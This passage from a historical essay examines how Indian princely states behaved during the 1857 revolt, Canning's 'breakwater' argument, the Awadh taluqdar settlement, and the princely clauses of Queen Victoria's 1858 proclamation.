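The contingent mutinied on the night of 14 June 1857 and killed several of its officers. Sindhia helped the survivors reach Agra, where the British held the fort with a weak garrison. He could not defeat the mutineers, so he kept them at Gwalior with pay and promises. They stayed until the autumn, by which time the British had recaptured Delhi. Then Tatya Tope, a commander serving Nana Sahib, drew them away. They beat a British force at Kanpur in late November before Sir Colin Campbell, the commander-in-chief, routed them on 6 December.

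Sindhia's own army deserted him the following year. Tatya Tope and the Rani of Jhansi needed a base after a series of defeats, so they marched on Gwalior. Sindhia went out to meet them on 1 June 1858, but most of his soldiers joined the rebels or refused to fight. His bodyguard put up some resistance before he fled to Agra. The rebels took his fort, guns and treasury and proclaimed Nana Sahib Peshwa. General Rose recaptured the city on 19 June, after fighting in which the Rani died, and restored Sindhia to the throne.

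### Indore, Bhopal and Kotah

At Indore, further along the road to Bombay, the conduct of the ruler, Holkar, is harder to judge. Some of his soldiers fired on the British Residency on 1 July 1857. Most of the contingent troops guarding it would not fight, and Colonel Henry Durand, the acting British agent, withdrew with the women and children. Sepoys at the nearby British station of Mhow mutinied the same night. Holkar, also in his early twenties, protested that his men had acted without orders, but Durand did not believe him.

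Captain Hungerford, who held the fort at Mhow, told Durand on 12 July that Durand seemed to have a "mistaken impression" of Holkar's intentions. In a letter reproduced in *Indian Antiquary Vol 55*, he wrote that Holkar was "as helplessly under the control of his mutinous troops" as the British had been under the control of theirs. Another letter in the same volume records that Holkar, at a British suggestion, sent a trusted officer to take charge of a contingent whose own officers had gone. It describes Holkar's soldiers as "still excited and mutinous", but quiet for the moment.

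These letters are good evidence of what an officer on the spot thought in July, though Hungerford could not have known what Holkar had intended on the 1st. Later accounts are more partisan. *Durand and Holkar*, a chapter in a large military history of the revolt, introduces Durand as one of the most remarkable men the Company produced. *A letter to H M Durand Esq*, a pamphlet addressed to the colonel's son, calls him the only Resident at an important court who "broke down completely" in the crisis.

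Durand's party escaped through Bhopal, a Muslim state under Sikandar Begum, regent for her daughter. Bhopal's contingent also mutinied, but the Begum kept order in her capital and among most of her own soldiers. She sent supplies to Rose's army when it marched through central India in 1858.

The Maharao of Kotah, a Rajput state, lost control altogether. On 15 October 1857 his soldiers murdered Major Burton, the British political agent, and two of Burton's sons. The mutineers then seized most of the city and confined the Maharao to his palace. Karauli, which had escaped lapse a few years before, sent troops to help him. A British force stormed the city on 30 March 1858.

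### Hyderabad

British officials worried most about Hyderabad, the largest state in the south. If the Nizam had rebelled, the revolt would have had a leading Muslim ruler outside Delhi who could draw on many armed men. The old Nizam died in 1857, and his son, Afzal-ud-Daula, succeeded him during the crisis. The dewan, or chief minister, Salar Jung, largely decided the state's policy.

Some cavalry of the Hyderabad contingent mutinied at Aurangabad in June. When a group of deserters reached the capital, Salar Jung arrested them and handed them to the Resident. On 17 July a crowd led by Turrebaz Khan, a Rohilla soldier, and a preacher named Alauddin marched on the Residency to free the deserters. The crowd included about 500 armed Rohillas, mercenaries of Afghan descent who served in the city. Salar Jung had warned the Resident, and the Company's Madras artillery drove the attackers off during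 the night. There was no further rising in the capital.

The Nizam's government also released troops for use elsewhere. *Special Letters from India* reports that the British sent more than half the contingent out of Hyderabad to fight rebels in British provinces. The contingent's officers had long believed that the men would not fight willingly against the Nizam. His choice therefore mattered militarily well beyond the city, since the contingent might have followed him into revolt.

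### Rewards and punishments

The British rewarded their allies largely with other people's land. *A Study of British Relations with the Native States of India, 1858–62* (1967) lists the states that the Government of India declared forfeit for rebellion in 1857–58 and the fate of most of them:

| Forfeited territory | What the British did with it |
|---|---|
| City and district of Delhi | Annexed |
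| Farrukhabad, on the Ganges | Annexed |
| Outlying Delhi lands, including the estates of Jhajjar | Gave parts to Patiala, Nabha and Jaipur |
| Banpur and Amjhera, in central India | Gave to Gwalior |
| Shorapur, in the Deccan | Gave to Hyderabad |
| Porahat, in Chota Nagpur | Gave to Saraikela and Kharsawan |
| Bijaraghogarh, in central India | Gave eleven villages to Nagod |
| Dhar, in central India | Restored in 1860, with a large part going to Bhopal |

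Two more states in central India, Tiroha and Shahgarh, lost their separate existence. The article concludes that the revolt made no significant change to the map of British India. In a marked break from Dalhousie's practice, Canning's government usually passed the land to another prince. This cost the treasury little and gave the loyal ruler a direct interest in his neighbour's defeat.

The Nizam received the largest financial reward. An 1860 treaty cancelled his debt of five million rupees and returned some of the districts he had handed over in 1853, though the British kept Berar. Sindhia got land and permission to enlarge his infantry, despite its conduct during the rebellion. The British also forgave a debt owed by Karauli. Kapurthala's raja acquired estates that rebels had forfeited in Awadh, and Rewa, Rampur and Charkhari gained land too. Outside India, Nepal recovered a strip of lowland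 in return for sending Gurkha troops against the rebels.

Canning held a series of durbars, or ceremonial courts, at which he presented robes and titles. The Nawab of Rampur received the title "Esteemed son of the English Government". In 1861 leading rulers joined a new British order of knighthood, the Star of India. The Begum of Bhopal questioned two officials at length about its purpose and then declared herself "in luck to get a star without going to heaven for it". But Salar Jung told the government that his master, the Nizam, feared his people would think less of him if he wore the robe of a British order, a reasonable fear because a knight accepts his rank from a superior.

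The British did not consistently match punishments to what had happened. Dhar's raja was a boy when the state's hired soldiers seized the fort, but the British confiscated his state and only later gave most of it back. Kotah's Maharao, a prisoner of his own army, kept his state but lost four guns from the salute that marked his rank. Holkar kept everything, although his troops had attacked a Residency. According to *A letter to H M Durand Esq*, the government planned in 1858 to give him honours and territory, but then gave him nothing. He may have received something, because *A Study of British Relations with the Native States of India, 1858–62* cites an official file on Indore among its references for rewards. But Durand's suspicions do seem to have counted against him.

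### Where the "breakwater" came from

The argument appeared in print, without the breakwater metaphor, before Canning made it famous. *Special Letters from India* complained in February 1858 that Dalhousie had told the Nizam's father the Company could crush him at will, and had then written the same of Ranbir Singh. Each ruler had since helped to rescue the British. It called Hyderabad's existence "a most valuable guarantee of the peace of Southern and Western India", and asked what would have become of the Deccan if Dalhousie had destroyed the state a year or two before the revolt.

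Canning made the breakwater argument in his despatch of 30 April 1860 to the Secretary of State for India, in which he recommended a general guarantee of the princes' successions. He wrote that the patches of native government had served as breakwaters to a storm that would otherwise have swept over the British in one great wave. Later writers repeat the sentence with small changes. The government published the despatch on 15 December 1860 in a gazette issued from Canning's camp.

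Seven weeks later, on 2 February 1861, The Spectator's *The Golden Bull of India* summarised the despatch and said that the states had "acted as breakwaters to revolt". It argued, for example, that without Gwalior the insurrection would have swept from Kanpur over Bombay, and that without the Nizam the British would have faced a Muslim rising across the entire south.

Canning may not have invented the breakwater image. *The Relations of the Government of India with the Indian States, 1858-1918*, a chapter in a later history, treats it as already fashionable in 1858, though it quotes no example from that year. The chapter also suggests that, with everybody praising the princes, it would have seemed ungracious to make them formally acknowledge how much power they had lost since signing their treaties, so the government left their obligations undefined. A footnote cites Durand's biography for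 a more sceptical view of the breakwaters, which is understandable given what happened to him at Indore.

Canning meant that India had been safer in 1857 because it contained separate states, not only because their princes had been loyal. On this view, a revolt that could spread through continuous British territory, with one army and one government, kept reaching states where a different ruler governed the people and paid the soldiers. If he was right, annexing the states would have made the revolt worse, even if the British had governed them well. Canning was also arguing for a policy when he wrote this, and giving the states as much credit as possible helped his case.

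### Why rulers stayed loyal

A prince who rebelled risked his throne, and this was probably the most common reason for caution. Sindhia also had little to gain from a rebel victory, because a restored Peshwa would have been his superior, at least in name, as earlier Peshwas had been to his ancestors. The Sikh rulers had no reason to want a Mughal emperor back in Delhi, since their own states had grown out of the collapse of Mughal power. But the rulers of Banpur, Shahgarh, Amjhera and Shorapur rebelled despite the risk to their thrones, or did enough to convince the British that they had.

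The loyal rulers may simply have expected the British to win, but this explains late offers of help better than early ones. The rulers of Patiala and Jind committed themselves in May 1857, when the British had just lost Delhi and had no army in front of it. With the Punjab garrisons close behind them, they may have judged British strength shrewdly, but they were still taking a risk. Ranbir Singh's men reached Delhi only days before the assault, though he was not necessarily waiting to see who would win. His father had been dying, and the march was long.

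Hedging is the hardest motive to identify, because a ruler playing for time and a ruler who had lost control would have behaved much the same. Both would write friendly letters to the British while paying the mutineers to stay quiet. Sindhia did this with his contingent, with the British agent's encouragement, and it counted as loyal service, but when Holkar sent similar assurances, Durand took them for treachery. Unlike Holkar, who never faced so clear a test, Sindhia showed that he was not hedging when he marched against the rebels in June 1858, since a hedging ruler had no need to fight.

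Fear of annexation seems to have influenced the princes in 1857 less than the argument for guarantees might suggest. The Spectator described their "common dread of extinction" as the one bond between them, and lapse was still official policy. Yet most of the Hindu rulers who stayed loyal did so without any assurance that an adopted son could succeed them. Their conduct shows that they were worth keeping as allies, but not that the British had to promise them anything to get their help. Canning's case for the promise therefore rested on its future effects.

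### Whether the states stopped the revolt

Rulers who stayed loyal to the British often could not keep their soldiers loyal. This happened twice in Gwalior, and also in Indore and Kotah, and the contingents of several states mutinied whatever their rulers wanted. The Spectator admitted that Sindhia remembered the "defection of his soldiery" with intense bitterness. The British had created the contingents and often recruited them from the same villages as the Bengal Army, so their mutinies are evidence about the Company's military system as much as about the states. The desertion of Sindhia's own troops is more damaging to Canning's argument, because a native ruler was supposed to have a special hold over his own army.

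Even so, a ruler who had lost his army could still be useful to the British, and Sindhia's case is the best single piece of evidence for the breakwater argument. He could not stop the contingent from mutinying, but his refusal to lead it helped to keep some 8,000 trained soldiers idle from June until the autumn of 1857, while Agra was weak and the siege of Delhi was undecided. He probably delayed them when they could have done the most harm.

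The Spectator's larger claim about Gwalior is doubtful. The revolt still broke out in July at Indore and Mhow, which lay beyond Gwalior on the road to Bombay. It more likely went little further because most of the Bombay Army stayed obedient and a column from the west reached Mhow at the beginning of August.

Its claim about the Nizam conflates two comparisons. A hostile Nizam would have been a disaster for the British, as the attack on the Residency suggests. But judging a policy of annexation requires asking what would have happened if British officials had ruled Hyderabad instead of the Nizam. *Special Letters from India* addresses this question and clearly implies that the result would have been disastrous. The rising in newly annexed Awadh supports that view. But Nagpur, Hyderabad's northern neighbour and also a recent annexation, stayed largely quiet. So did the Madras provinces to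 the south, which had been under direct rule for half a century and had their own army, which did not join the revolt.

Bundelkhand, the region around Jhansi, allows a closer comparison because annexed territory and princely states lay side by side there. Jhansi, under direct British rule, rebelled in June 1857. Neighbouring Orchha and Datia, which still had their rulers, did not, and that autumn Orchha's troops attacked Jhansi, then held by the Rani. These cases support Canning's argument, but the rulers of Banpur and Shahgarh, also princely states in the region, joined the revolt and fought Rose's army in 1858. Unlike an annexed district, where the British had only a garrison, a princely state could provide an ally, but whether it did depended on the ruler, his quarrels with his neighbours and whether his soldiers would obey him.

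## The turn toward aristocracies in British thinking and in Awadh

Canning's breakwater argument was about princes who had kept their states. Some politicians in London drew a broader lesson from the revolt, which they thought the British had provoked by forcing reform on people attached to their own customs and ruling families. The British did not restore the king of Awadh, and his former kingdom stayed part of British India. But within three years of annexing it, they were handing much of its countryside back to the taluqdars, the great landholders whose power they had set out to break in 1856.

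### Disraeli's explanation of the revolt

In the summer of 1857 the Whig government in London treated the revolt as an army mutiny, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer put it down to a sudden impulse caused by superstition. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservative opposition in the House of Commons, disagreed. In a speech on 27 July, printed in the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, *Motion for papers*), he asked whether this was a military mutiny or a national revolt, and answered that the sepoys were "not so much the avengers of professional grievances as the exponents of general discontent".

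In a flattering account of the conquest, Disraeli argued that until about 1848 the British had governed India by respecting "Nationality". He said they had entered most territories promising to protect the people's laws, property and religion, and that India had too many states, faiths and languages for any alliance to overwhelm a government that kept its word. He also called the princely states "safety valves", because their armies gave restless young men a career that British India could not offer. Willoughby, the Bombay councillor who wrote the case for annexing Satara, had dismissed the same idea nine years earlier.

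Disraeli argued that the annexation of Satara began a new system in which the government acquired more land to raise money, because the revenue from the land it already held could hardly grow. He grouped the resulting grievances under three heads. The first was the destruction of native authority, where he dwelt on lapse and, according to Hansard, called adoption the "very corner stone" of Hindu society. The second was property. He complained that officials were examining the titles of landowners who paid no land tax, and he had heard that the estates they had seized were worth £500,000 a year in Bengal and £370,000 in Bombay. The third was religion, where he cited Bibles in government schools and two recent laws, one allowing converts to keep their inheritance and the other allowing Hindu widows to remarry.

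He said the annexation of Awadh then united people who had distrusted one another. Lapse had threatened only Hindu dynasties, but the king of Awadh was Muslim, and his removal convinced Muslim princes that they shared an interest with the Hindu rajas. By his account, the British had undone their own policy of divide and rule.

The speech was careless with facts. Dalhousie had refused to let certain adopted heirs take a throne, which Disraeli wrongly described as abolishing the law of adoption. The British case against the king of Awadh rested on the treaty of 1801, yet Disraeli said that nobody had accused the king of breaking a treaty. Most princes of both religions sided with the British, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a common alarm caused the revolt. His explanation fits the landholders of Awadh much better. The next day Marx wrote in *The Indian Question*, an article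 for an American newspaper, that the three-hour speech would be better to read than it had been to hear. The Commons rejected Disraeli's motion without a vote.

Stubbings (2016), in *British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt*, argued that the Conservatives meant what they said, although an opposition leader had obvious reasons to attack a government in trouble. They valued locality and prescription, the principle that long possession gives a right, and they defended the aristocracy, landed property and the established church in Britain on similar grounds. Company officials and Awadh's deposed royal family had also supplied them with criticism of the annexation. The Conservatives concluded that British exploitation and westernisation had caused both the mutiny and the popular rising. Holding office in 1858 was a good test of their sincerity, because these opinions nearly brought down their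 government.

### The confiscation of Awadh

On 3 March 1858, as the British prepared to retake Lucknow, Canning sent Sir James Outram, the last Resident and now Chief Commissioner of Awadh, a proclamation to issue when the city fell. *The Confiscation of Oude*, a newspaper report from that August, printed the text. Canning named six loyal landholders who would keep their lands as hereditary owners, and promised rewards to others who could prove similar loyalty. He declared all other land in the province "confiscated to the British Government", which would dispose of it as it saw fit. Landholders who submitted at once would keep their lives and honour if they had not murdered any English people, but anything more would depend on British justice and mercy.

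Canning's covering letter was milder. He thought an offer of mercy before Lucknow fell would look like weakness, so he wanted to threaten first and forgive afterwards. He suggested that Outram send the less committed rebels home if they gave security for good behaviour, though this would not entitle them to their land. He also suggested enlisting some of the least compromised as temporary police.

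Outram protested on 8 March. *Lord Canning's Oudh Proclamation*, a chapter in a Victorian history that takes Canning's side, summarises Outram's letter. Outram doubted that a dozen landowners in the province had given the rebels no help, so almost every landowner would lose his property. He wrote that the settlement of 1856 had treated these men unjustly, and that they had turned against the British only after the mutineers had virtually ended British rule there. He wanted to treat them as honourable enemies. He predicted that they would fight a guerrilla war that would kill thousands of Europeans if they lost their lands, but would help to restore order if they kept them, which would allow the army to leave.

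In reply Canning added a sentence promising generous treatment, and possibly the return of former rights, to those who promptly helped to restore order, but otherwise he held firm. He conceded that the people of Awadh were not in the same position as those who had been British subjects for longer, but denied that the land settlement had driven the landholders to revolt. He thought they had resented equal laws, the loss of their arbitrary powers and the order to disband their armed followers.

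The proclamation reached London before this correspondence. Lord Ellenborough, the minister responsible for India in Lord Derby's new Conservative government, answered it in April with a severe despatch. He wrote that the king's family had always been faithful to the British, however badly it had governed, and that the British had deposed the king without first telling him that the treaty of 1837, which would have made this unlawful, was not in force. The people had lost a government that, "however bad, was at least native", and the settlement had then taken from the most influential landholders what they believed was theirs. He complained that Canning had spared only a few people, unlike other conquerors, who had punished a few and pardoned the rest. Ellenborough asked Canning to soften the proclamation in practice but did not order him to withdraw it.

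The Lords debated the matter on 7 May, as Hansard records. Derby distinguished the sepoys, who had broken an oath, from the "revolted but loyal people of Oude", meaning loyal to their own king. He compared the landowners to feudal chiefs with armed retainers, and said that a man with only his weapons to protect his property would not surrender. He would have accepted the proclamation if its order had been reversed, so that it first restored property to all who submitted and then confiscated it from those who fought on. The Whig Lord Granville said that the landowners had always oppressed the people and that, according to the Company's directors, they had no legal right to their estates.

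Ellenborough had shown his despatch to John Bright, a radical MP, so that the Commons would learn of it. Its publication caused an uproar because it rebuked a Governor-General who was still fighting a war. Ellenborough took sole responsibility and resigned. The opposition moved to censure the government, but dropped the motion after Outram's protest arrived from India and turned out to agree with the despatch.

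This episode supports Stubbings's interpretation. The whole Cabinet had approved the despatch, and attacking Canning put the government at risk, so party advantage is a poor explanation. But respect for inherited right was only part of the case for leniency. Outram also favoured leniency, largely for military reasons. Ellenborough had annexed Sind as Governor-General in 1843, and neither he nor Derby proposed to return Awadh to its king.

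### The taluqdars get their estates back

In June 1858 Canning still thought that the villages had the better moral claim to the land. In his formal defence of the proclamation, he wrote that many taluqdars had built up their estates by plundering village communities. He believed that in abstract justice the estates should return to the villages, but that the practical difficulties were insuperable. He proposed instead that the government keep forfeited land and use it to reward loyal villages and individuals. Marx observed the same month that people who favoured settling directly with the cultivators defended the confiscation. Ending the taluqdars' ownership would have removed the main legal obstacle to their plan.

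Canning instead used the confiscation to benefit the taluqdars. Robert Montgomery, who had replaced Outram in the spring, was already accepting their submissions, and in October 1858 Canning ordered a new settlement with the taluqdars based on their position before the annexation. He explained that the villagers had not valued what the British had done for them. The 1856 settlement had given many of them land at the taluqdars' expense, yet during the revolt they again obeyed the taluqdars and joined them against the British. Canning took this almost as an admission that the villagers' rights were inferior, and reasoned that the government should work through the men the villagers actually obeyed.

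The villagers' conduct does not prove as much as Canning thought. They had held their new rights for about a year when British authority collapsed, and the taluqdars still had guns and forts. A villager who stayed loyal to the British would have had nobody to protect him. The settlement had also overtaxed some of the people it was supposed to help. The mutual dependence Mukherjee described gives Canning's policy a firmer basis than loyalty does, but it also suggests that villagers had little choice.

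Outram had given a more practical reason for the change. *The Oudh Proclamation* quotes his view that the village proprietors lacked the influence to be useful and that order required a return to the taluqdari system "for the next few years". He meant this as a temporary measure, but Canning made it permanent.

Taluqdars held about 23,500 villages when the British annexed Awadh. The settlement of 1856 left them about 13,600, and the new one restored most of the rest. Sir Charles Wood, by then Secretary of State for India, told the Commons in July 1859 that most of the taluqdars who submitted in the first ten months had been admitted to a settlement. According to Hansard, he added that they held their land on condition of active assistance. The government excluded those who refused to submit. Beni Madho fought on and lost his remaining villages, and the British used such estates to reward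 loyal men.

The offer of land probably did not end the war. A letter from Lucknow in March 1858, summarised in the British Library catalogue, cited spies' reports that the taluqdars had resolved to hold their forts against the government, as Outram had predicted. Mukherjee found that they submitted only when British troops had become too strong in their neighbourhoods, and that the resistance was still fairly coordinated at the end of 1858. Restoring the estates probably did more to prevent another revolt than to end this one.

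In October 1859 Canning held a durbar at Lucknow and presented the taluqdars with sanads, formal grants from the government. Each sanad gave the holder a permanent right to his estate, which he could sell or leave to his heirs. In return he had to pay the land revenue, surrender his arms, destroy his forts, help to prevent crime and remain loyal. He also had to respect the existing rights of the people who held land under him, although the sanad did not define these exactly. Canning also gave some taluqdars, including men who had recently fought the government, powers as magistrates and revenue officers.

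Parliament debated whether this amounted to abandoning the proclamation. According to Hansard, James Wilson, a former minister, asked in June 1858 about a claim that Montgomery had cancelled it. Hansard also records the Marquess of Clanricarde arguing the opposite in March 1859, that Canning had never swerved from the confiscation and that officials were resettling the province on that basis. The courts came to agree with Clanricarde. The Oudh High Court (1944) held that the proclamation had transferred all the land to the government, apart from the estates of the six loyal men, and that every later title had to come from a government grant. Even a taluqdar who held the same villages his grandfather had ruled therefore owned them because the British had granted them to him.

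The Oudh Estates Act of 1869 gave the grants a basis in statute. It provided for official lists of the taluqdars, who numbered a little under three hundred and held more than half the province. The act confirmed their titles, let them leave their estates by will, and set rules of inheritance for those who left no will. Many estates passed whole to a single heir, by family custom or because the sanad required it. This protected the great estates from the subdivision that had broken up many small states in Gujarat. The taluqdars gained security and considerable local power, but they remained subjects and landlords under British courts and district officers.

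### Metcalf and Mantena on the change in ideas

The historian Thomas Metcalf, in *The Aftermath of Revolt*, treated the Awadh settlement as part of a conservative reaction across British India. Before 1857, he argued, reforming officials had believed that law, education and secure property rights would change Indian society and that ordinary people would be grateful. The rebellion destroyed much of that confidence. The British came to see Indians as deeply attached to custom and looked for allies among princes and landlords, whom they regarded as society's natural leaders. They still built railways and canals but became much more cautious about interfering with religion and social life.

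Karuna Mantena's *Alibis of Empire* (2010) focused more on how the British justified their rule. Liberal writers had defended the empire as a means of improving its subjects and perhaps preparing them to govern themselves. Mantena argued that after 1857 this defence gave way to the claim that native societies were fragile traditional communities that would dissolve on contact with modern institutions. On this view, Britain had to rule to protect them, and to do so through their own institutions and chiefs. She traced the argument to Sir Henry Maine, the jurist whose view of divisible sovereignty officials applied to the princely states, and followed it into later theories of indirect rule. She called such claims alibis because they attributed the empire's continuation to the nature of Indian society and left the British less answerable for it.

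Metcalf's account better explains the decisions in Awadh. Maine published his first major book, *Ancient Law*, in 1861, two years after Canning had handed out the sanads, so his theories could not have prompted those decisions. They help more to explain why later officials regarded an emergency arrangement as the proper way to govern India. Stubbings adds an older source for the change, since the Conservatives already had reasons to respect inherited authority. So did officials such as Clerk and Low, who had opposed particular annexations before the revolt. The rebellion greatly strengthened their case.

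### What did not change

Reform continued after 1857, even as British policy turned toward the aristocracies. Wood had drawn up a plan for government schools and universities in 1854. Universities opened in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras in 1857. Lord Stanley, Derby's Secretary of State for India, confirmed the plan in 1859. The laws on converts' inheritance and widows' remarriage, which Disraeli had blamed for much of the religious alarm, also stayed in force.

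The government also continued to protect tenants against landlords. In 1859, the year of the taluqdars' sanads, an act for Bengal gave cultivators who had held their land for twelve years a right to remain on it. John Lawrence, Viceroy from 1864 to 1869, belonged to a school of officials who distrusted great landed families, and he pressed for similar rights in Awadh. The taluqdars resisted, and the Awadh rent act of 1868 gave the right of occupancy only to a small class of tenants who had formerly owned their land. Lawrence had lost most of the argument, but the dispute shows that the government was not wholly converted to supporting the aristocracy.

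Support for direct rule also survived. Ross Mangles, a director of the Company, told the Commons in early 1858 that annexing Awadh had been just and necessary and had not contributed appreciably to the mutiny. Argyll was still defending Dalhousie's annexations in 1865. Stubbings's thesis, *Conservatism and British imperialism in India*, follows the conflict between conservative and liberal ideas of empire up to the First World War.

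## Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858

On 2 August 1858 Queen Victoria signed the act that transferred the Company's powers to the Crown. While Canning was settling Awadh, Derby's government drew up a proclamation in her name to announce the change, and officials read it out across India on 1 November. It covered religion, public employment and an amnesty for rebels, and three of its sentences dealt with the princes.

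### The drafting in August 1858

That summer in the House of Commons, John Bright had asked for a royal proclamation that would offer an amnesty, tolerate all religions, and uphold Indian property titles and the rights of adopted heirs. According to *Empress Queen Victoria and India* (Taylor, 2018), Derby and his colleagues had settled most of the contents by 9 August, when he saw the Queen on the eve of her departure for Prussia. These included the acceptance of all existing treaties with Indian rulers.

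It is not certain who wrote the first draft. *The Trial of the King of Dehli, and the Queen’s Proclamation*, a chapter in a Victorian history of the revolt, names Derby. Some evidence points instead to his son, Lord Stanley, the minister responsible for India. The notes to *British Conservatism and the Indian Revolt* cite a draft of 11 August among Stanley's papers, and another minister, Spencer Walpole, sent Stanley his comments on the text. When the Queen objected, she asked Derby to "write it himself", which suggests she did not think he had written the draft. Stanley's office may have produced a text that Derby revised, but the draft among Stanley's papers does not prove that Stanley wrote it.

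Lord Malmesbury, the Foreign Secretary, who was travelling with the Queen, showed her the draft at Potsdam. She told him it "must be almost entirely remodelled". Malmesbury agreed about the tone and complained to Derby that it read like "a respectable magistrate's notice".

Queen Victoria's most serious objection to the draft concerned religion. Ministers anxious to satisfy evangelical opinion had claimed for her a "power of undermining" India's religions. She wanted the proclamation to say instead that her attachment to her own faith would keep her from interfering with anyone else's, according to a letter by Malmesbury quoted in *The Queen's Urdu* (Ingram, 2024). In the final text, which followed this closely, she affirmed the truth of Christianity and disclaimed "the right and the desire" to impose it.

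She also wanted to speak as "we" throughout instead of referring to the British government, and to promise prosperity in stronger terms than the draft's "relief of poverty". Ministers made both changes. She had also asked them to say that Indians would be equal to her other subjects, but they wrote only that she owed both the same "obligations of duty". The Cabinet and the court kept the text to themselves until December, so Parliament can hardly have weakened the wording, although Pillai (2018) blamed it for doing so in *The empress and her dominion*.

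Accounts also differ on how Derby handled her objections. According to the Victorian chapter, a telegram from Malmesbury warned him that she was dissatisfied, and he found the faults and rewrote the draft before her memorandum arrived. Taylor found that Derby replied to the memorandum by saying the text had already gone to the printers, so he could not check it against her list. He believed, however, that he had avoided everything she disliked. Both accounts may be right if Derby revised the text after the telegram and sent it to the printers before the memorandum came. In that case, some of what she asked for may be missing because her memorandum arrived too late.

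Queen Victoria's known objections concerned religion, tone and the treatment of her own subjects, not the princes. The clauses on the princes therefore seem to have come from the ministers, who had decided to accept the treaties before she saw a draft. It is unclear which minister or official chose the words. Sir George Clerk, who as Governor of Bombay had opposed the annexation of Satara, was by then the senior official under Stanley, and Taylor mentions that he discussed the text's translation with Derby and Stanley. So an opponent of lapse was close to the drafting, though this doesn't show that he wrote any of it.

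### The clauses on the princes

In the first clause, the Queen accepted all the treaties and engagements the Company had made with the princes and promised they would be "scrupulously maintained". This reassured rulers who had clear written terms. It also preserved the contradictions in the older treaties. The Rao of Kutch remained absolute master of his territory, yet the British kept their right to correct his abuses. A ruler without a treaty, such as the Raja of Pudukkottai, gained little from this clause.

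The same sentence also placed a duty on the princes, since the Queen looked for "the like observance on their part". Princes who had given up their foreign relations, agreed to pay for troops or promised to follow a Resident's advice had to go on doing so. The duty was equal on paper, but in practice the British government still decided what the treaties meant. It could judge whether a prince had broken his obligations, while a prince who thought the British had broken theirs had no independent judge to turn to.

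The next sentence began, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions". Ten years earlier Willoughby had wanted to extend British rule on every fair occasion, and Dalhousie had thought it a duty to take whatever was legally due, so this was a clear change of policy. Unlike the neighbouring clauses, however, it expressed a wish rather than a promise. The "present" possessions also included the annexed states of Satara, Nagpur, Jhansi and Awadh, and officials read the proclamation aloud at Nagpur and at Lucknow, the old capital of Awadh, as they did in other towns under British rule.

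The Queen then promised to "sanction no encroachment" on the dominions or rights of others, and to let nobody attack her own with impunity. How much this protected a prince depended on what counted as an encroachment. Dalhousie had never considered a lapse an encroachment, since he believed a lapsed state already belonged to the British. An official who still believed this could have argued that a family which held on to such a state was infringing the Queen's rights. The promise about encroachment would not have ruled out this argument, though it would have been hard to reconcile with her wish for no more territory.

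Lastly, the Queen promised to respect the "rights, dignity, and honour" of the princes as her own, though she did not list the rights. This went further than the treaties because it applied equally to rulers without treaties, and because dignity and honour covered matters of rank and ceremony, which mattered greatly to the princes. She added that she wished the princes, "as well as our own subjects", to enjoy the prosperity and social advancement that only "internal peace and good government" could secure.

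That wording placed the princes outside the body of her subjects, which suited rulers who thought of themselves as allies. It also introduced the question of how well they governed into a promise to respect them. The British had annexed Awadh on the ground of bad government, and a Resident who wanted reforms could now quote the Queen in support. Ingram saw a blend of Mughal and English Utilitarian ideas of just rule in the Urdu version of this passage. He also followed the historian Bernard Cohn, who found two conflicting theories in the proclamation as a whole, a feudal one based on loyalty between the Queen and the great men of India and a liberal one based on a government's duties to its people.

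### Section 67 and the Queen's word

The Queen's first promise to the princes, to keep the Company's treaties, repeated an existing legal obligation. Section 67 of Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India*, which took effect two months before the proclamation, had made all of the treaties "binding on Her Majesty". The proclamation told the princes about this obligation in her own name and in languages they could read.

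Under Section 67, people could enforce the Company's contracts and debts against the Secretary of State for India in the same courts where they could have sued the Company. Parliament declared the treaties binding but named no court to enforce them, so a prince who believed that the British had broken his treaty could only complain to the British.

Other parts of the act preserved the powers that had alarmed the princes. Section 1 gave the Queen every right the Company might have exercised over any territory, and defined "India" to include lands she might later acquire through those rights. Section 59 kept the directors' lawful orders in force until someone changed them. On a plain reading, the Crown inherited the claim of lapse and the directors' 1849 ruling on adopted heirs along with the treaties.

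The Queen's other promises to the princes were not backed by statute, so they depended on her ministers and viceroys choosing to honour them. The courts gave the proclamation little weight even where they had jurisdiction. In 1882, as Taylor recorded, the Calcutta High Court ruled that acts of the Indian legislature took precedence over it. The ruling did not concern the princes directly, since those acts did not ordinarily extend to their states. But if the proclamation could not override a statute even in British India, a prince had little reason to expect a court to enforce it for him.

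### What the Queen did not promise

Bright had asked for a promise about adopted heirs, but the ministers left it out, and the word "adoption" does not appear in the proclamation. Yet *The Trial of the King of Dehli, and the Queen’s Proclamation* reports that princes and landowners took the document as a charter that made their right to adopt "absolutely inviolate". Ingram cited the modern historians Barbara and Thomas Metcalf for the similar view that it reversed Dalhousie's policy on adoptions.

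After the Queen's proclamation of 1858, the British could still refuse consent to a ruler's adopted heir, and the princes had to wait for Canning's separate guarantee of 1860–62. People have understandably read the proclamation as protecting such heirs, because a ruler without a son could reason that a Queen who wanted no more land would have no motive to reject his.

The Queen also set no limit on interference in the states. She ordered her officials to abstain from it only in matters of religion. She did not say what a Resident could demand of a ruler, or how badly a ruler had to govern before the British stepped in. In some of the old treaties, the Company had promised to stay out of a ruler's domestic affairs. Those promises survived, though their practical value was uncertain. Rulers whose treaties had no such clause got no new protection. Renouncing annexation may have made interference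 more likely, because the British could no longer deal with a badly governed state by annexing it.

The Queen offered a full pardon to most rebels who went home before 1 January 1859, but people who had taken part in murdering British subjects could expect no mercy. She guaranteed the leaders of the revolt only their lives. A prince who had led his men against the British could therefore surrender with some hope of avoiding execution, but with no promise about his throne.

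### The reading at Allahabad and the princes' thanks

Canning received the final text on 17 October, which left him two weeks to have it translated, printed and distributed. His private secretary, Lewin Bowring, oversaw the translations, and some local officials got their copies as late as the 27th. The main ceremony took place on 1 November at Allahabad, where Canning then had his headquarters. Ingram, drawing on a contemporary history, described a platform covered in crimson cloth and a gilded chair for Canning, now the Queen's first Viceroy. An official read the proclamation in English and then in Urdu. The British had already removed the previous sovereign, Bahadur Shah, the last Mughal emperor. Earlier that year a British court had tried him in his own palace at Delhi and sentenced him to transportation for life.

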